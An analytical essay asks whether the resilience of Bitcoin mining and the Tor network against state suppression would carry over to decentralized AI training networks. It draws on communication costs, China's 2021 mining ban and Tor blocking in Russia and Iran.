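# Does the censorship resistance of Bitcoin and Tor carry over to distributed AI training?

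## The analogy and the distinction that limits it

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no issuing bank. Thousands of independently owned machines keep its ledger and compete for new coins in a guessing game known as mining. Tor is a network of volunteer-run computers, called relays, that pass internet traffic along so that an observer cannot easily link users to the sites they visit. Both still run despite government attempts to suppress them. Since about 2024, several start-ups have been training AI models in a way that looks similar, using computers that belong to many owners and communicate over the ordinary internet. Some founders and investors in this field expect this kind of training to be just as hard to shut down.

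### What the advocates claim

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024), by Alexander Long of the company Pluralis Research, is the fullest early statement of the analogy. Bitcoin miners, who earn coins for their work, have assembled a pool of machines that draws far more electricity than any AI cluster, and Long expects contributors who earn a share in a model to do something comparable for AI. Long argues that a few people can cut the power to a data center, but a model spread over a swarm of contributors keeps running while enough of them stay online to hold it, and a valuable model could go on attracting new contributors. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the main danger of the proposal.

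Others advertise the same property as a benefit. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes Psyche, the company's training network, as "fault-tolerant and censorship-resistant" because coordination happens on the Solana blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The blockchain stores the list of participants, the current phase of the run, and the random numbers that determine which data each participant trains on. The chips that do the training are elsewhere, in buildings where someone pays for the electricity, and an uncensorable ledger does not by itself protect them.

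In 2026 Ben Lilly, who writes an investment newsletter, explicitly compared distributed AI training to Bitcoin. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *AI's Bitcoin Moment*, Lilly predicts that governments will try to ban open AI models and fail, and sees a larger opportunity in peer-to-peer training networks built like Bitcoin, where people supply computing power to train a model instead of to secure a currency. Lilly is also promoting an investment, since the piece likens investing in the field to buying Bitcoin in 2014.

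Engineers who build distributed training systems usually claim less than censorship resistance. In *Agora*, a technical report from Pluralis, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) want to use scattered chips that data centers cannot use, and to let contributors own what they train. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) want to make more AI work possible without the giant cloud companies. Independence from a cloud company is much easier to achieve than survival against a hostile government, but evidence for the first is often cited as evidence for the second.

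### Work that splits and work that does not

The standard objection to the analogy is that Bitcoin's machines and an AI cluster's machines do different kinds of work. Computer scientists call a job embarrassingly parallel when it splits into pieces that can run without communicating. Mining fits this definition because each machine tests guesses on its own. So did SETI@home, a project launched in 1999 in which volunteers' computers searched radio-telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life. Gensyn's *GPT@home*, which argues for decentralized training, notes that those computers never had to communicate with each other.

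Training a large model in the usual way is a tightly coupled job, meaning that its pieces must exchange results often and each waits for the others. In *Rethinking Distributed Computing for the AI Era*, published in Communications of the ACM, Akshay Mittal contrasts older data-processing jobs, which divide cleanly, with language model training, in which machines must keep synchronizing updates to as many as hundreds of billions of numbers. The term fits Tor a little awkwardly because Tor's relays mostly move data and compute little, but one user's traffic crosses only a few relays, and the rest of the network does not wait for them.

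How much a job suffers from slow links depends on its communication-to-computation ratio, the data a machine must exchange for each unit of computing it does. Jim Gray, a database researcher at Microsoft, based a rule of thumb on the inverse of this ratio, processor instructions per byte. In *Distributed Computing Economics*, Gray (2003) estimated that a dollar then bought either a gigabyte of internet traffic or about ten trillion instructions, so sending work to a distant computer broke even at 10,000 instructions per byte. He thought it became attractive at around 30,000, and in the conclusion he raised the threshold to 100,000 instructions per byte, or a day of processor time per gigabyte.

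SETI@home easily met this threshold, with twelve hours of computing on half a megabyte of data. Gray's example of an ideal job, searching a range of cryptographic keys, also met it easily, because the job takes in a few kilobytes and can then run for days. Bitcoin mining is a similar search.

One of Gray's other examples matters more for AI. Researchers at Cornell simulated a crack spreading through a solid object. The job took in about 100 megabytes, produced 10 gigabytes and ran for more than seven processor-years, which comes to over a million instructions per byte. By Gray's rule, which is based only on the data entering and leaving a job, it should have been well suited to widely distributed computers. But it needed a tightly connected cluster, because the pieces of the simulated object had to exchange data with each other throughout the run.

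Language-model training also requires a lot of computation per byte of data. Avraham and colleagues trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 500 billion tokens (word fragments). Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, by the usual estimate, and a token is roughly four bytes of text, so this model needed about 13 billion operations per byte of training text. That is more than 100,000 times Gray's strictest threshold. Judged only by the text going in and the model coming out, training would be ideal work to distribute over the internet.

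### How training makes machines wait

In each small step of training, the model makes predictions on a batch of examples, and backpropagation works backward from the errors to compute a gradient, a list with one adjustment for every parameter. The update then applies those adjustments. When many machines share the job, each usually holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and works on its own part of the batch. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* divides this kind of step into a computation phase, in which each site computes a local gradient, and a synchronization phase, in which the sites exchange gradients and update their copies with the combined result. If the model is too large for one machine, its parts must sit on different machines, which must also exchange intermediate results within every step. Toth and Oprisa concede that backpropagation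 is "inherently global", and that merely splitting it across unreliable home devices produces "the centralized cluster in disguise".

A simple formula captures the cost:

utilization = compute time / (compute time + exposed communication time)

Exposed communication time is the part of the exchange during which the machine has nothing to compute. A hypothetical machine that computes for 30 seconds per step and then idles for 90 seconds while gradients cross a slow link has a utilization of 30/120, or 25%. With a chip twice as fast, it computes for 15 seconds but still idles for 90, so its utilization drops to 15/105, or about 14%. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites measurements with this pattern, in which utilization falls fastest on high-end chips such as Nvidia's H100 as training spreads over more and faster machines.

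The hypothetical machine can raise its utilization in two ways. It can send data in the background while it computes, which hides 30 of the 90 seconds and lifts utilization to 33%. Or it can train alone for a hundred steps before exchanging anything, which gives 3,000/3,090, or 97%. Low-communication methods such as Google's DiLoCo work this second way. But the replicas drift apart between exchanges, and the formula measures only how much of the time a machine is busy, not whether a hundred steps taken alone improve the model as much as a hundred shared ones.

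Real home connections are slower than the hypothetical one. Avraham and colleagues estimate that a single gradient exchange over a home connection takes tens of minutes, while a training step in a data center takes less than a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a 671-billion-parameter model would take about 5,000 years to train if it were synchronized after every batch over typical home upload speeds of 60 megabits per second.

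A smaller model helps only to a limited extent, because it reduces computation and communication in the same proportion. A replica with *N* parameters that processes *b* tokens per step performs about 6*Nb* operations. It also moves about 8*N* bytes, because each gradient entry takes four bytes and averaging sends it roughly twice. The ratio is 0.75*b* operations per byte, which does not depend on *N*. An H100 running at a realistic 400 trillion operations per second performs about 53 million operations in the time a 60-megabit link takes to send one byte. To spend even half its time computing, the chip would have to process about 71 million tokens between exchanges. That is more than the 63 million tokens in the entire batch in Epoch AI's example, which all the machines in the run share.

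So nobody in the field proposes to run the ordinary training procedure over home connections. Gensyn cites newer methods in calling the critics' view "increasingly outdated", and the claim has some merit. Avraham and colleagues compressed the traffic between machines about a hundredfold and averaged only a small fraction of the parameters at a time, in the background. Their 40-day run used 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, and reached 63% of the efficiency of a conventional H100 setup. Epoch AI thinks training over the internet is probably feasible even at the scale of the largest models, but doubts that decentralized developers can gather enough chips this decade. Spreading out still leaves a training run with idle chips or a somewhat worse model, whereas a miner loses almost nothing by it.

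That burden also depends on the kind of AI work. The arithmetic above describes pretraining, the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and an update makes the better ones more likely. Separate machines can write the attempts, and Epoch AI notes that these machines often use a copy of the model two to five steps out of date, which leaves time for new parameters to arrive. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. Each request can be answered independently, so when the model fits on a single machine, inference can be spread across many machines with almost no communication between them.

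### Who coordinates the machines

People in this debate often use "distributed" and "decentralized" interchangeably, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes a distinction. In distributed training, a central entity coordinates computing resources at several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, a community contributes the computing resources without a central coordinator. The paper's example is INTELLECT-1, a model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained with outside contributors.

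Both kinds of training draw on the same technical advances, so progress in one tends to help the other, but politically they have little in common. A distributed run has an owner whom a court can summon, and governments may well want such runs. For example, *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) examines distributed training as a way for Europe to catch up with the United States and China despite scarce power at any single site.

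Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training protocol was yet fully decentralized. Agora, a year later, is still only partly decentralized. It is permissionless, meaning that anyone who meets the technical requirements can join, and no contributor holds the whole model. But every machine joins through one component, the Authorizer, which checks its software and assigns it a place. Pluralis also hosts the services that monitor the run and save checkpoints, the stored copies from which training can resume. A government with power over Pluralis could stop machines from joining without having to find any contributors.

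### Which resilience, and against whom

"Hard to shut down" can mean that a network is hard to find, that it survives the loss of machines, or that it recovers afterwards. A network can have any one of these properties without the others.

Being hard to find matters because plans to regulate AI through its hardware assume that large training runs are visible. Kryś and colleagues describe the conventional data center as an attractive target for oversight because it is easy to detect and few companies own one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes seriously the sceptical view that this visibility could erode within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling.

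The property engineers test most is whether training survives losing machines, but they test it against accidents and ordinary turnover. Machines joined the Agora run 669 times and left 607 times, and the run kept its speed. In smaller experiments, Avraham and colleagues saw training degrade once fewer than about 85% of machines completed the averaging step, and recover after the system dropped the failing ones. These results are good evidence that training can survive contributors switching off their computers at night, but weaker evidence that it could survive a police operation, which might remove every machine in a country on the same morning, along with the people who run the Authorizer.

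A run that does not survive can still be recovered if a checkpoint exists somewhere safe. Only the work done after that checkpoint is lost, but someone must restart the run and find machines to replace the missing ones. Long's worry that a valuable model would keep drawing in new contributors is about recovery, and it assumes that suitable chips are available.

Whether distributed AI training can resist censorship depends on the opponent. A single state can seize machines, cut their power, block traffic and prosecute owners, but only within its own reach, and operators can rebuild abroad with hardware they carry out or buy there. A coalition of states that controls the chip supply is a different adversary. No such coalition exists for this purpose, but people have drawn up plans for one. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) discusses a proposed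 agreement under which every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be registered with a group of states led by the United States and China.

The chip supply is narrow enough to make the idea worth considering. Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen, who mapped alternatives to concentrated AI for the Decentralization Research Center in October 2026, found working alternatives in nearly every area except chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training. Kryś and colleagues also expect export controls to stay relevant, since low-communication methods change how developers can use chips without reducing how many they need. Such a coalition could weaken a training run without finding it, by refusing to sell replacement chips as the existing ones fail or become outdated.

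## Bitcoin mining after China's 2021 ban

China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, when it was the world's biggest mining country. The ban is a good test of whether distributed computing can survive opposition from a single state, because the network lost more than half of its capacity within weeks and the public ledger recorded the effects. How far the result applies to distributed AI training depends on what mining machines do and how little they rely on one another.

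### How a machine mines

Bitcoin's ledger is a chain of blocks, each of which holds a batch of transactions. To add a block, a miner must produce a valid header, an 80-byte summary of the block. *Block Chain*, part of Bitcoin's developer documentation, lists six fields:

| Bytes | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Version | The set of rules the block follows |
| 32 | Previous block hash | A fingerprint of the preceding block's header |
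| 32 | Merkle root | A fingerprint of all the transactions in the block |
| 4 | Time | When the miner started on this header |
| 4 | nBits | The target, in a compact format |
| 4 | Nonce | A number the miner can set freely |

The machine runs the header twice through SHA-256, a function that turns any data into an effectively random 256-bit number called a hash. If the hash is no larger than the target, the block is valid; otherwise, the machine changes the nonce and tries again. The nonce is four bytes long, which allows about 4.3 billion values, and a modern machine runs through them in under a tenth of a second, according to Stratum V2's *SV2 in Detail*, which documents a protocol for mining traffic. The machine then changes something else, such as the time or the list of transactions, and starts over.

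Nobody knows a better method than guessing. With a target *T*, each guess succeeds with probability *T*/2^256. Bitcoin software usually expresses the target as a difficulty, which is the easiest permitted target divided by the current one. At the easiest target about one hash in 2^32 succeeds, so at difficulty *D*:

expected hashes per block = *D* × 2^32

ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reports a difficulty of 126.23 trillion for July 2026, which works out to about 5.4 × 10^23 hashes per block. The whole network was then computing about 868 exahashes per second (EH/s), where an exahash is 10^18 hashes. At that speed a block takes 10.4 minutes on average, close to the protocol's ten-minute target. A single machine computing 200 trillion hashes per second would need about 86 years on average to find a block.

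Every guess has the same chance of success, whatever other machines are doing. A machine that has failed for a year is no closer to finding a block than one that started a minute ago, so switching it off destroys no partial result. Miners do not have to agree on who tries which numbers, because each normally directs the reward to its own address. This changes the list of transactions and therefore the Merkle root, so their headers differ.

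### What a machine sends and receives

Few miners can wait 86 years for a payment, so most join a pool, which combines many machines and divides the rewards according to the work each has done. The pool sends each machine a job containing the parts of a header it needs to start guessing. The machine proves it is working by sending back shares, which are hashes that meet an easier target set by the pool but usually miss the network's target.

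KanoPool's *Worker Difficulty* explains that the pool adjusts the easier target until a typical machine finds about 18 shares per minute, or about 26,000 a day. A machine twice as fast gets a target twice as hard and sends the same number of shares. By Stratum V2's figures, messages in the older version of the mining protocol average about 100 bytes, so the shares and the pool's replies total about 5 megabytes a day. Jobs are usually smaller than a kilobyte, and sending one every 30 seconds would add about 3 megabytes a day.

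*What you need to know about ASIC miner and network bandwidth*, a guide from the equipment seller D-Central, gives a somewhat higher total of 10 to 50 megabytes a day for a machine that computes 200 trillion hashes per second. Fifty megabytes a day averages about 4.6 kilobits per second. A 60-megabit-per-second home upload connection could therefore carry the traffic of about 13,000 of these machines, though it is far too slow for the ordinary training of a large model.

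Such a machine computes at least 350 billion hashes for every byte it exchanges. A hash takes many instructions, but even if it took only one, mining would exceed Gray's strictest threshold for distant computing by a factor of more than three million. Faster chips raise this ratio because the traffic stays the same. In ordinary training, a faster chip on the same link spends more of its time waiting.

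Miners' work does depend on other miners in one way. Each block header contains the hash of the previous block, so when one miner finds a block, all the others have to start building on it. Until a machine learns of the new block, its guesses are wasted. Spark's *Stratum V2* estimates the delay in switching to a new block at about 325 milliseconds under the older protocol, which wastes roughly 4.9 hours of a machine's work per year, or about 0.05% of its time. The newer protocol shortens the delay by sending the new block's hash in a separate 32-byte message.

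Individual miners work hard to save these milliseconds because their profit margins are thin, but the network as a whole can tolerate much longer delays. With a ten-second delay after every block, a machine would still do useful work about 98% of the time, although its owner would earn less than competitors with better connections.

Pools coordinate miners centrally, and a government can pressure them. In most pools the operator chooses which transactions go into a block, so a government could order the operator to leave some out. Partly for that reason, Stratum V2 gives miners the option to choose transactions themselves. A miner whose pool closes can still switch to another and lose almost nothing, because no pool holds anything the miner needs for the next guess. The Authorizer in Pluralis's Agora run is harder to replace than a pool.

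### The fall and the recovery

China cracked down on Bitcoin mining in June 2021 and banned it entirely in September. The government cited financial stability and energy conservation as its reasons for the ban, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) found that China's share of mining was already falling sharply before June, based on data that mining pools had shared with the University of Cambridge.

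The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the global hash rate, the number of hashes all miners compute per second, hit a low of 57.47 EH/s on June 27, 2021. That was about 30% of its level before the ban. By December 21, just under six months later, it had recovered to 193.64 EH/s, close to its pre-ban level, and in February 2022 it set a new record of 248.11 EH/s.

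The 30% figure probably exaggerates the loss. Analysts infer the hash rate from the current difficulty and how quickly blocks appear. A normal day has about 144 blocks, and chance alone typically moves that number by around 8%, or more when blocks are scarce. The center's country figures imply monthly averages of about 120 EH/s for both June and August, so the network spent little time near its low.

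Much of the new capacity appeared in the United States, where mining grew from 42.74 EH/s in August 2021 to 70.97 EH/s in January 2022. The center suggests that cheap electricity, available hosting space and favorable laws attracted miners to states such as Georgia, Texas and Kentucky. But American mining had already grown from 15.74 to 26.18 EH/s in the first half of 2021, so some of the later growth would probably have happened without the ban.

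Kazakhstan, which borders China, was a less stable refuge. It hosted 18.1% of the network's hashrate in August 2021, and its own hashrate peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October. Repeated power outages followed, along with a week-long internet shutdown in January 2022. The government raised taxes on miners and began cracking down on unregistered ones. By mid-2026 the country's hashrate had fallen to about 15 EH/s and it had dropped out of the top ten, according to a quarterly estimate from the mining company Luxor (Philpot 2026, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*).

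Russia's mining capacity fell from 13.56 to 8.74 EH/s between August 2021 and January 2022, while its central bank was lobbying for a Russian ban. Capacity there has since grown to about 162 EH/s, the second-largest total in the world. Miners needed only a few countries at any given time to tolerate mining and have cheap power and room for more machines, so they did not depend on any one of these countries.

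### Mining that continued in China

Some mining machines never left China. In the Cambridge data, China's hash rate drops to zero in July and August 2021, then jumps to 30.47 EH/s in September, or 22.29% of the world total. In January 2022 its share was still 21.11%.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance does not believe that so much mining restarted in a single month, because finding or building sites takes longer. Its method relies on where miners appear to be when they connect to pools, which they can disguise. Germany and Ireland, for instance, have sizable shares in the data, but the Centre found no mining industry in either. More likely, many Chinese miners kept working through the summer while appearing to be abroad, and had become less careful about hiding their country by September.

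This complicates the usual explanation that Bitcoin survived because its machines moved. Between August and January the network grew by about 67 EH/s, while reported capacity rose by about 28 EH/s in the United States and 40 EH/s in China, which together account for the entire increase. China's actual contribution was smaller, because part of its reported rise came from machines that had been running all along but were previously counted under another country. Still, the data are consistent with many miners having defied the ban.

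Mining in China has continued since then. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put the country's share of global hashrate at 14.1%, or about 145 EH/s, in late 2025, and Philpot's estimate for mid-2026 is 12.2%, or about 115 EH/s. Both estimates rank China third, after the United States and Russia. Luxor and the Cambridge center use different data, so the drop from 21% to 12% is not a reliable measure of decline.

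Still, a determined and capable state has failed to eliminate mining within its borders in five years. China's 115 EH/s is twice the global hashrate on its lowest day in 2021, though this doesn't mean China has twice as many machines as the world had then, because newer machines are much faster.

How hard China has been trying to suppress mining is less clear. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025), summarizing a Reuters report, attributes mining's return to cheap electricity and surplus data-center capacity in energy-rich provinces such as Xinjiang. Philpot writes that tighter enforcement in Xinjiang kept reducing underground capacity, and China's total fell by 8% over the year to mid-2026 while the American total rose by 7%. Stricter enforcement seems to reduce mining somewhat, so the 2021 ban may not show what China could do if it made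 suppressing mining a top priority.

### How the protocol lowers its own workload

The countries that took in miners helped to restore Bitcoin's capacity, but the network could have kept running without them. After every 2,016 blocks, which should take two weeks, the software on each participant's computer recalculates the difficulty. Bitcoin Wiki's *Difficulty* describes the rule, which amounts to:

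new difficulty = old difficulty × (20,160 minutes / minutes the last 2,016 blocks took)

Suppose half of all mining machines disappear just after an adjustment. Blocks take 20 minutes on average, so the next 2,016 blocks take four weeks instead of two. The formula then halves the difficulty, and the remaining machines produce a block every ten minutes again. Every participant can read the block times from the ledger and make the same calculation, so no authority has to notice the loss or decide on a response.

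In mid-2021, Bitcoin's mining difficulty lagged behind a fall in computing power. John D. Cook's *Bitcoin mining difficulty* (2026) plots hash rate against difficulty and shows a visible gap during that period. In early July the protocol cut the difficulty by about 28%, the largest single reduction in Bitcoin's history. A cut that large means the preceding 2,016 blocks had taken more than 19 days, or almost 14 minutes each. Users waited longer for their transactions to go through, but the ledger did not stop.

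The rule also gives the remaining miners a reason to expand. Each new block pays a fixed number of coins, however many machines are competing. If half the machines leave, each remaining machine earns about twice as many coins once the difficulty has adjusted. American miners therefore had a strong incentive to plug in more machines in the second half of 2021, including any that Chinese owners were selling.

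The same mechanism works when miners shut down for economic reasons. After Bitcoin's price fell by about half from its October 2025 peak, miners switched off older machines, and some began converting their sites to AI data centers. By July 2026 difficulty was 19.9% below its peak. In October the network's weekly average hashrate was back above 1,000 EH/s, according to NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Hashrate Reclaims One Zettahash As Mining Competition Rebounds* (2026).

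A sudden enough loss would still do serious damage. If 90% of the machines vanished at once, blocks would take 100 minutes each, and the next adjustment would be 20 weeks away. The protocol limits each adjustment to a factor of four, so the first would only bring the average down to 25 minutes, and a full correction would take another five weeks.

A smaller network is also easier to attack, because anyone with more than half of the hashing power can keep chosen transactions out of the ledger. A government that seized half the machines and ran them, instead of switching them off, would nearly have that power. Bitcoin did not face such an attack in 2021.

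Training has no equivalent of the difficulty adjustment. The computation needed to reach a given model quality does not shrink when machines disappear. If a run planned for 90 days loses half its machines on day 30, the remaining 60 days of work take 120, and the run ends on day 150. The developer could train a smaller model or stop early, but the result would be weaker.

Bitcoin can shrink its workload because its hashes are used only for the competition among miners. They show that a miner has spent real resources, and only the amount relative to other miners' spending matters. If everyone computes half as many hashes, the ledger still works, though with less protection against attack. A training network could copy Bitcoin's payment rule and divide a fixed reward among the remaining participants, which might attract replacements, but this would not reduce the amount of training left to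 do.

### Electricity and chips

Mining machines are easy to find by their electricity use, which is high and constant. A machine like the one in the traffic example draws about 3.5 kilowatts, roughly as much as three average American homes. In spring 2025 Kuwait, which was short of power, searched houses in the Al-Wafrah area for miners. Its electricity ministry said that some of the houses were using many times the normal amount of electricity, and that consumption in the area fell by more than half after the operation.

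The Kuwaiti authorities wanted the electricity back and could use meter readings to find miners, without inspecting internet traffic or identifying anyone on the Bitcoin ledger. The same approach would work against AI hardware of similar size, since a server with eight H100 chips draws around 10 kilowatts. A home computer with one graphics card would be much less noticeable, but it would also contribute much less to a training run.

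Cutting off the power also works against miners whose location is known. Iran had been mining bitcoin with subsidized electricity to get around sanctions. After American and Israeli strikes damaged its energy infrastructure in February 2026, its hash rate dropped from about 9 to 2 EH/s and stayed there, by Philpot's estimate. The drop had little effect on the rest of the network because Iran had contributed less than about 1% of the total hash rate.

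Venezuela reaffirmed a nationwide ban on mining in May 2026, and its hash rate rose from about 5 to 6 EH/s. This growth is not necessarily evidence that the ban has failed. An analyst whom Philpot quotes attributes most of the country's mining to the state itself, which is cracking down on private miners who use the residential grid.

Bitcoin also depends on specialized hardware. Competitive miners use chips that only compute hashes, and the main manufacturers, Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan, are all Chinese, according to Bitcoinist's *China's Bitcoin Mining Isn't Dead*. China banned mining on its own territory but did not stop these companies from selling machines abroad, which is partly why miners in Texas could replace the capacity China had lost. AI developers cannot count on the same access to hardware, since the United States already restricts exports of advanced accelerators.

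If a group of states stopped the sale of mining chips, existing machines would gradually wear out, and the difficulty would fall along with the hash rate. By the Bitcoin Wiki's calculation, producing a block every ten minutes at the minimum difficulty of 1 takes about 7 million hashes per second, a rate ordinary computers can reach. Such a network would run, but anyone who still owned specialized machines could attack it very easily. Miners need specialized chips to beat other miners, whereas a large training run needs powerful chips even without competition.

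## Tor and BitTorrent under state blocking

Tor and BitTorrent, a system for sharing large files, have both lasted for more than twenty years despite blocking orders, lawsuits and police raids. Both exist to move data, so their survival suggests that a network can withstand a crackdown even if it needs far more bandwidth than Bitcoin. A Bitcoin mining machine exchanges at most about 50 megabytes a day, which may have helped Bitcoin survive China's ban.

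### What a Tor relay does

When someone opens a website through Tor, the software on their computer picks three relays, called the guard, the middle and the exit, and wraps the request in three layers of encryption. Each relay removes one layer and forwards the rest. *Sociotechnical Aspects of Tor Relay Rejection* (Dejaeghere, Goffaux et al., 2026) explains that each relay can identify only its immediate neighbors. The guard receives the user's internet address and the exit receives the destination's, but neither receives both.

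A Tor relay can run on modest hardware. The Tor Project, the nonprofit that develops the software, recommends at least 512 megabytes of memory for a small relay, expects it to use less than 200 megabytes of disk space, and considers any modern processor adequate. Connection speed matters more, and the project requires at least 10 megabits per second and recommends 16.

According to the Tor Project, one copy of the Tor software on a modern processor can relay about 400 to 450 megabits per second in each direction. At that rate, a 3.5 GHz processor would spend about 65 cycles on each byte. Even at several instructions per cycle, that is far below Gray's break-even point of 10,000 instructions per byte. Tor is therefore a very poor candidate for distribution by Gray's rule, but the rule is about saving money on computing, and Tor's operators pay for bandwidth because they want to forward data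 for others.

A relay also holds no long-running work that would be lost if it failed. When it disappears, the connections through it break, and the users' software builds new paths through other relays. If a tenth of all relays failed at once and users had chosen relays evenly, about 27% of three-relay paths would break (1 − 0.9³).

Tor has been through losses of roughly this size. Nine special relays called directory authorities publish an hourly list of the relays that users' software may choose from. Since 2019 they have periodically dropped relays running outdated software, and the largest round excluded about 10% of the network. In simulations, Dejaeghere and colleagues found that the exclusions gave attackers only a marginal advantage in identifying users, and that normal relay turnover mattered more.

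The authorities are a point of central control, somewhat like the Authorizer in Pluralis's Agora run, because users never reach a relay that is missing from the list. But volunteers in several countries run the nine authorities, so a government would have to gain power over a majority of them to control the list.

### How much data each user gets

In early December 2026, Tor had 10,322 relays with a combined capacity of 1,338 gigabits per second, according to Nothing to Hide's *Tor Network Health Dashboard*, which a group of relay operators compiles from Tor Project data. The average relay can carry about 130 megabits per second. At that rate it would forward 1.4 terabytes a day, about 28,000 times the maximum a mining machine exchanges in a day.

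The number of users is less certain, because an anonymity network cannot simply count them. The Tor Project counts how often users' software requests the list of relays and divides the daily total by ten, its guess at how many requests an average user's software makes per day. Software that is connected all day makes about 15 requests, so it counts as one and a half users. The result estimates how many people are connected at any one time. *Tor is Powered by you* (arturom, 2026), a fundraising post for the project, puts that number at more than four million.

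Dividing capacity by users gives about 335 kilobits per second each. However, the same data uses up capacity at three relays on its way to an ordinary website, so the useful figure is a third of that:

1,338 Gbit/s / (4 million users × 3 relays) ≈ 110 kbit/s per user

This is an upper limit on the average, because relays do not always run at full capacity. It may also be too high by a factor of two, since Nothing to Hide's *Tor relays* notes that Tor's bandwidth statistics add incoming and outgoing data together. In the talk *Tor censorship attempts in Russia, Iran, Turkmenistan*, Dingledine (2023) gave a range of two to eight million daily users, which at today's capacity would mean about 56 to 220 kilobits per second per user.

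Traffic measured on Snowflake, a system in which volunteers' web browsers serve as temporary entry points to Tor, supports a figure of this size. In *Snowflake, a censorship circumvention system using temporary WebRTC proxies*, Bocovich, Breault and colleagues (2024) reported an average of 35,000 simultaneous users and 2.7 gigabits per second in March 2024, or about 77 kilobits per second per user.

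An individual Tor user needs little bandwidth on average, but the relays need a lot, and most of them are in a few countries friendly to Tor. Weighted by how likely users are to pick each relay, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States together account for 66% of the network, and the European Union for 76%. Three hosting networks carry about a third of the whole network. Tor's survival so far is little evidence of what would happen if European governments decided to shut it down.

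### Russia from 2021 and Iran in 2022

Most governments that want to stop Tor have few relays on their own territory, so they block their citizens' access instead. The list of relays is public, so a censor can block every address on it. Tor has unlisted entry points, called bridges, for people in these countries, and Snowflake is one way to reach the network through a bridge.

Russia had more than 300,000 daily Tor users before some of its internet providers began blocking Tor on December 1, 2021. *Responding to Tor censorship in Russia* (ggus, 2021) put this at 15% of all Tor users, the second most of any country. In mid-December, the share of Russian networks blocking Tor rose from about 20% to about 50%, according to the Tor Project's event log, which cites the censorship monitor OONI.

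Many people moved to the routes that still worked. Bocovich and colleagues report that Snowflake had almost 2,000 simultaneous users worldwide at the start of December and four times as many two months later. By May 2022, they report, about 70% of users were in Russia. Russia had tried to block Snowflake too, but an update restored access within a few weeks.

Still, a rise from 2,000 to 8,000 is small next to the 300,000 Russians who used Tor before the block. In early 2024, Snowflake's roughly 35,000 users made up a quarter of all bridge users. That implies about 140,000 bridge users worldwide, fewer than half the number Tor once had in Russia alone. Some Russians could still connect directly, because not every provider blocked Tor at all times, but many probably gave up. Dingledine, one of Tor's founders, called the number who had switched to bridges impressive but "definitely not all of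 them", and warned that each further step in the contest makes connecting harder for ordinary users.

Tor's user estimates may understate the losses because, until a software change in January 2026, they could include unfinished requests from people whose connections a censor had cut off.

Snowflake's user numbers rose and fell faster in Iran. Protests broke out there on September 16, 2022, after the death of Mahsa Amini, and the government responded with internet shutdowns and extra blocking. Iran accounted for 1% of Snowflake's users on September 20 and 67% four days later. On October 4 Iran found a way to block the Snowflake software, and the number of users fell almost as quickly as it had risen. The number began to recover after the developers released fixes.

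The service also got worse for those who could reach it. *PTPerf* (2023), a performance comparison of routes into Tor, found that test downloads over Snowflake stayed slower for months after the September surge. One reason was the number of new users. Another was a bug that the developers introduced in September, when they rushed out performance improvements, and did not fix until March 2023.

Some of Snowflake's other setbacks had nothing to do with governments. In March 2024 a cloud company stopped supporting a feature Snowflake relied on, and users and traffic immediately fell by about 30%. Two months later an update asked volunteers to confirm their consent, and Snowflake lost about 60,000 of their browsers because many did not notice the request. A volunteer network that is hard for a censor to stop can still depend on a few companies and on one team's software releases.

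### The position in 2025 and 2026

Tor use in Russia was still growing in late 2025, as the government blocked more websites and apps. But Russia had also begun restricting its mobile networks to approved Russian services for several hours at a time. In the Tor Project's *User support report for November 2025* (2025), users report that Tor fails completely during these periods, and the Tor Project found no change in December. On ordinary connections, the contest between censors and Tor's developers continues. *Staying ahead of censors in 2025* (meskio and shelikhoo, 2025) reports that Russian censors identified most bridges of a newer type in June 2025, and the developers had to change how they distributed those bridges. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Russia Crackdown on Bypassing Online Censorship* (2026) reported that Russia was also stepping up its efforts to block VPNs, commercial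 services that many people use to get around censorship, and to remove them from app stores.

Iran went further and disconnected the country from the global internet. The Tor Project's log lists national shutdowns in June 2025, from January 8 to 27, 2026, and again from February 28, when the war with the United States and Israel began. During the third, the Tor Project's support team wrote that only a limited number of approved services remained accessible and that users reported most circumvention tools had stopped working.

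A state can defeat Tor within its borders, at least for a while, if it accepts enough damage to its own economy. Most governments have preferred partial blocking because a shutdown also stops banks, shops and offices. Turkmenistan is an exception, and Dingledine said in 2023 that there was no technical solution to a government that tolerates so much collateral damage. Even so, the number of people there reaching Tor through bridges jumped from near zero to over 5,000 in April 2025.

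None of these shutdowns took away the relays in Germany or the Netherlands. Deliberate overloading, however, has strained the relays themselves. Kovacs reported in November 2026 (*Tor Updates DoS Defenses Again as Relay Attacks Continue*) that attackers were still flooding volunteers' relays with traffic. Tor kept running through these attacks and through an earlier one on the whole network, which lasted from June 2022 to April 2023.

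A national shutdown would affect an AI training run differently from Tor. An Iranian who lost access to Tor for 19 days in January 2026 could use it normally once the connection returned, but a machine that dropped out of a training run for that long would have an outdated copy of the model and need to download a new one. The other participants could continue during the shutdown only if enough of the run's computing power was in other countries.

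### BitTorrent and the importance of timing

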